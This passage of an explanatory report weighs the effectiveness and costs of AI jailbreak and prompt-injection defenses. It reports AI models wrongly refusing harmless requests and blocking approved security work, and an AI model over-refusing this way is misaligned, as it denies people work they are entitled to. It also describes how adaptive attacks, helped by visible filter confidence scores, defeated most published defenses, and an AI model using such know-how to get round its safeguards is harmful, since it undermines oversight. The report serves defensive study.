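Adding a targeted defense doesn't guarantee robustness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defense, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For one model trained to ignore planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% on a standard test to 96% under adapted attacks. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%.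 Human testers, recruited through a competition with more than 500 participants, found successful attacks in every case they examined.

These results are a good reason to distrust any defense that has been tested only against a fixed list of known attacks. They are weaker evidence about the filters that Anthropic uses, which were not among the 12. At least three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were small classifiers, and they let the automated attacker see each filter's confidence score, which a deployed service could hide. They also gave attackers plenty of compute because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all. The tests by Anthropic and the UK Institute measure how much work it takes to break a defense, and a defense can greatly increase that work without being unbreakable.

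Nasr and colleagues write that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks failed, while training that searched for new attacks as the model learned gave meaningful robustness. OpenAI's training against prompt injection is closer to the successful kind because it uses an automated attacker. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

### What the defenses cost

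If Anthropic's figures are typical, compute is no longer the main burden of running a filter. Testing takes much more compute. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated attacks on Astra used 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 23 years on a single A100. The estimate covers only the model under attack, not the models that generated the attacks.

Wrongful refusals are rare overall but common in some fields. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested the guarded version of Astra on biology questions. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

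Safeguards are a bigger obstacle for security researchers. In OpenAI's tests of defensive work, Astra's completion rate on tasks that involved writing a proof-of-concept exploit was 2.4% with its standard safeguards and 92% with the settings for approved defenders. The safeguards therefore cause most of the lost usefulness, and OpenAI has to vet people to restore it.

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it set a wider safety margin than for earlier models, blocking some harmless requests to be more certain of catching harmful ones. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that, on one independent test of agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, while the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks its safeguards redirected to an older model. The overall score of 22.0% implies that the safeguards redirected about 15% of the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens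 Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August, Anthropic had reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85%, though it still barred work in areas such as virology and toxicology.

Staff time is harder to price. The 2025 bounty program paid $95,000 for work that would take one full-time person more than two years, not counting the time of the researchers who built the classifiers and graded the results. A company must also keep people available to fix new jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened and tested its protections.

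A developer has to weigh these drawbacks against the harm of a successful attack. One leaked answer may do little damage if the attacker needs many. Sharma and colleagues assume, for illustration, that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step of a long process. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all ten answers in a ten-step process is 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because it works at nearly every step.

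A single jailbreak can also be expensive for the model's developer. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to both models on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control directive. One jailbreak technique had prompted the controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the models were back by July 1 with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The suspension cost Anthropic up to 19 days of sales of its two newest models.

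At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a filter blocks 500 conversations in a million. If it also prevents one serious misuse in that million, then by a rough calculation it is worth running whenever that misuse would do more harm than 500 mistaken refusals and slightly less than 1% more compute. That is easily true of help with a biological weapon but not of an offensive joke. This may be why the model in Davies's example took five hours to break on biological weapons and ten minutes on other topics.
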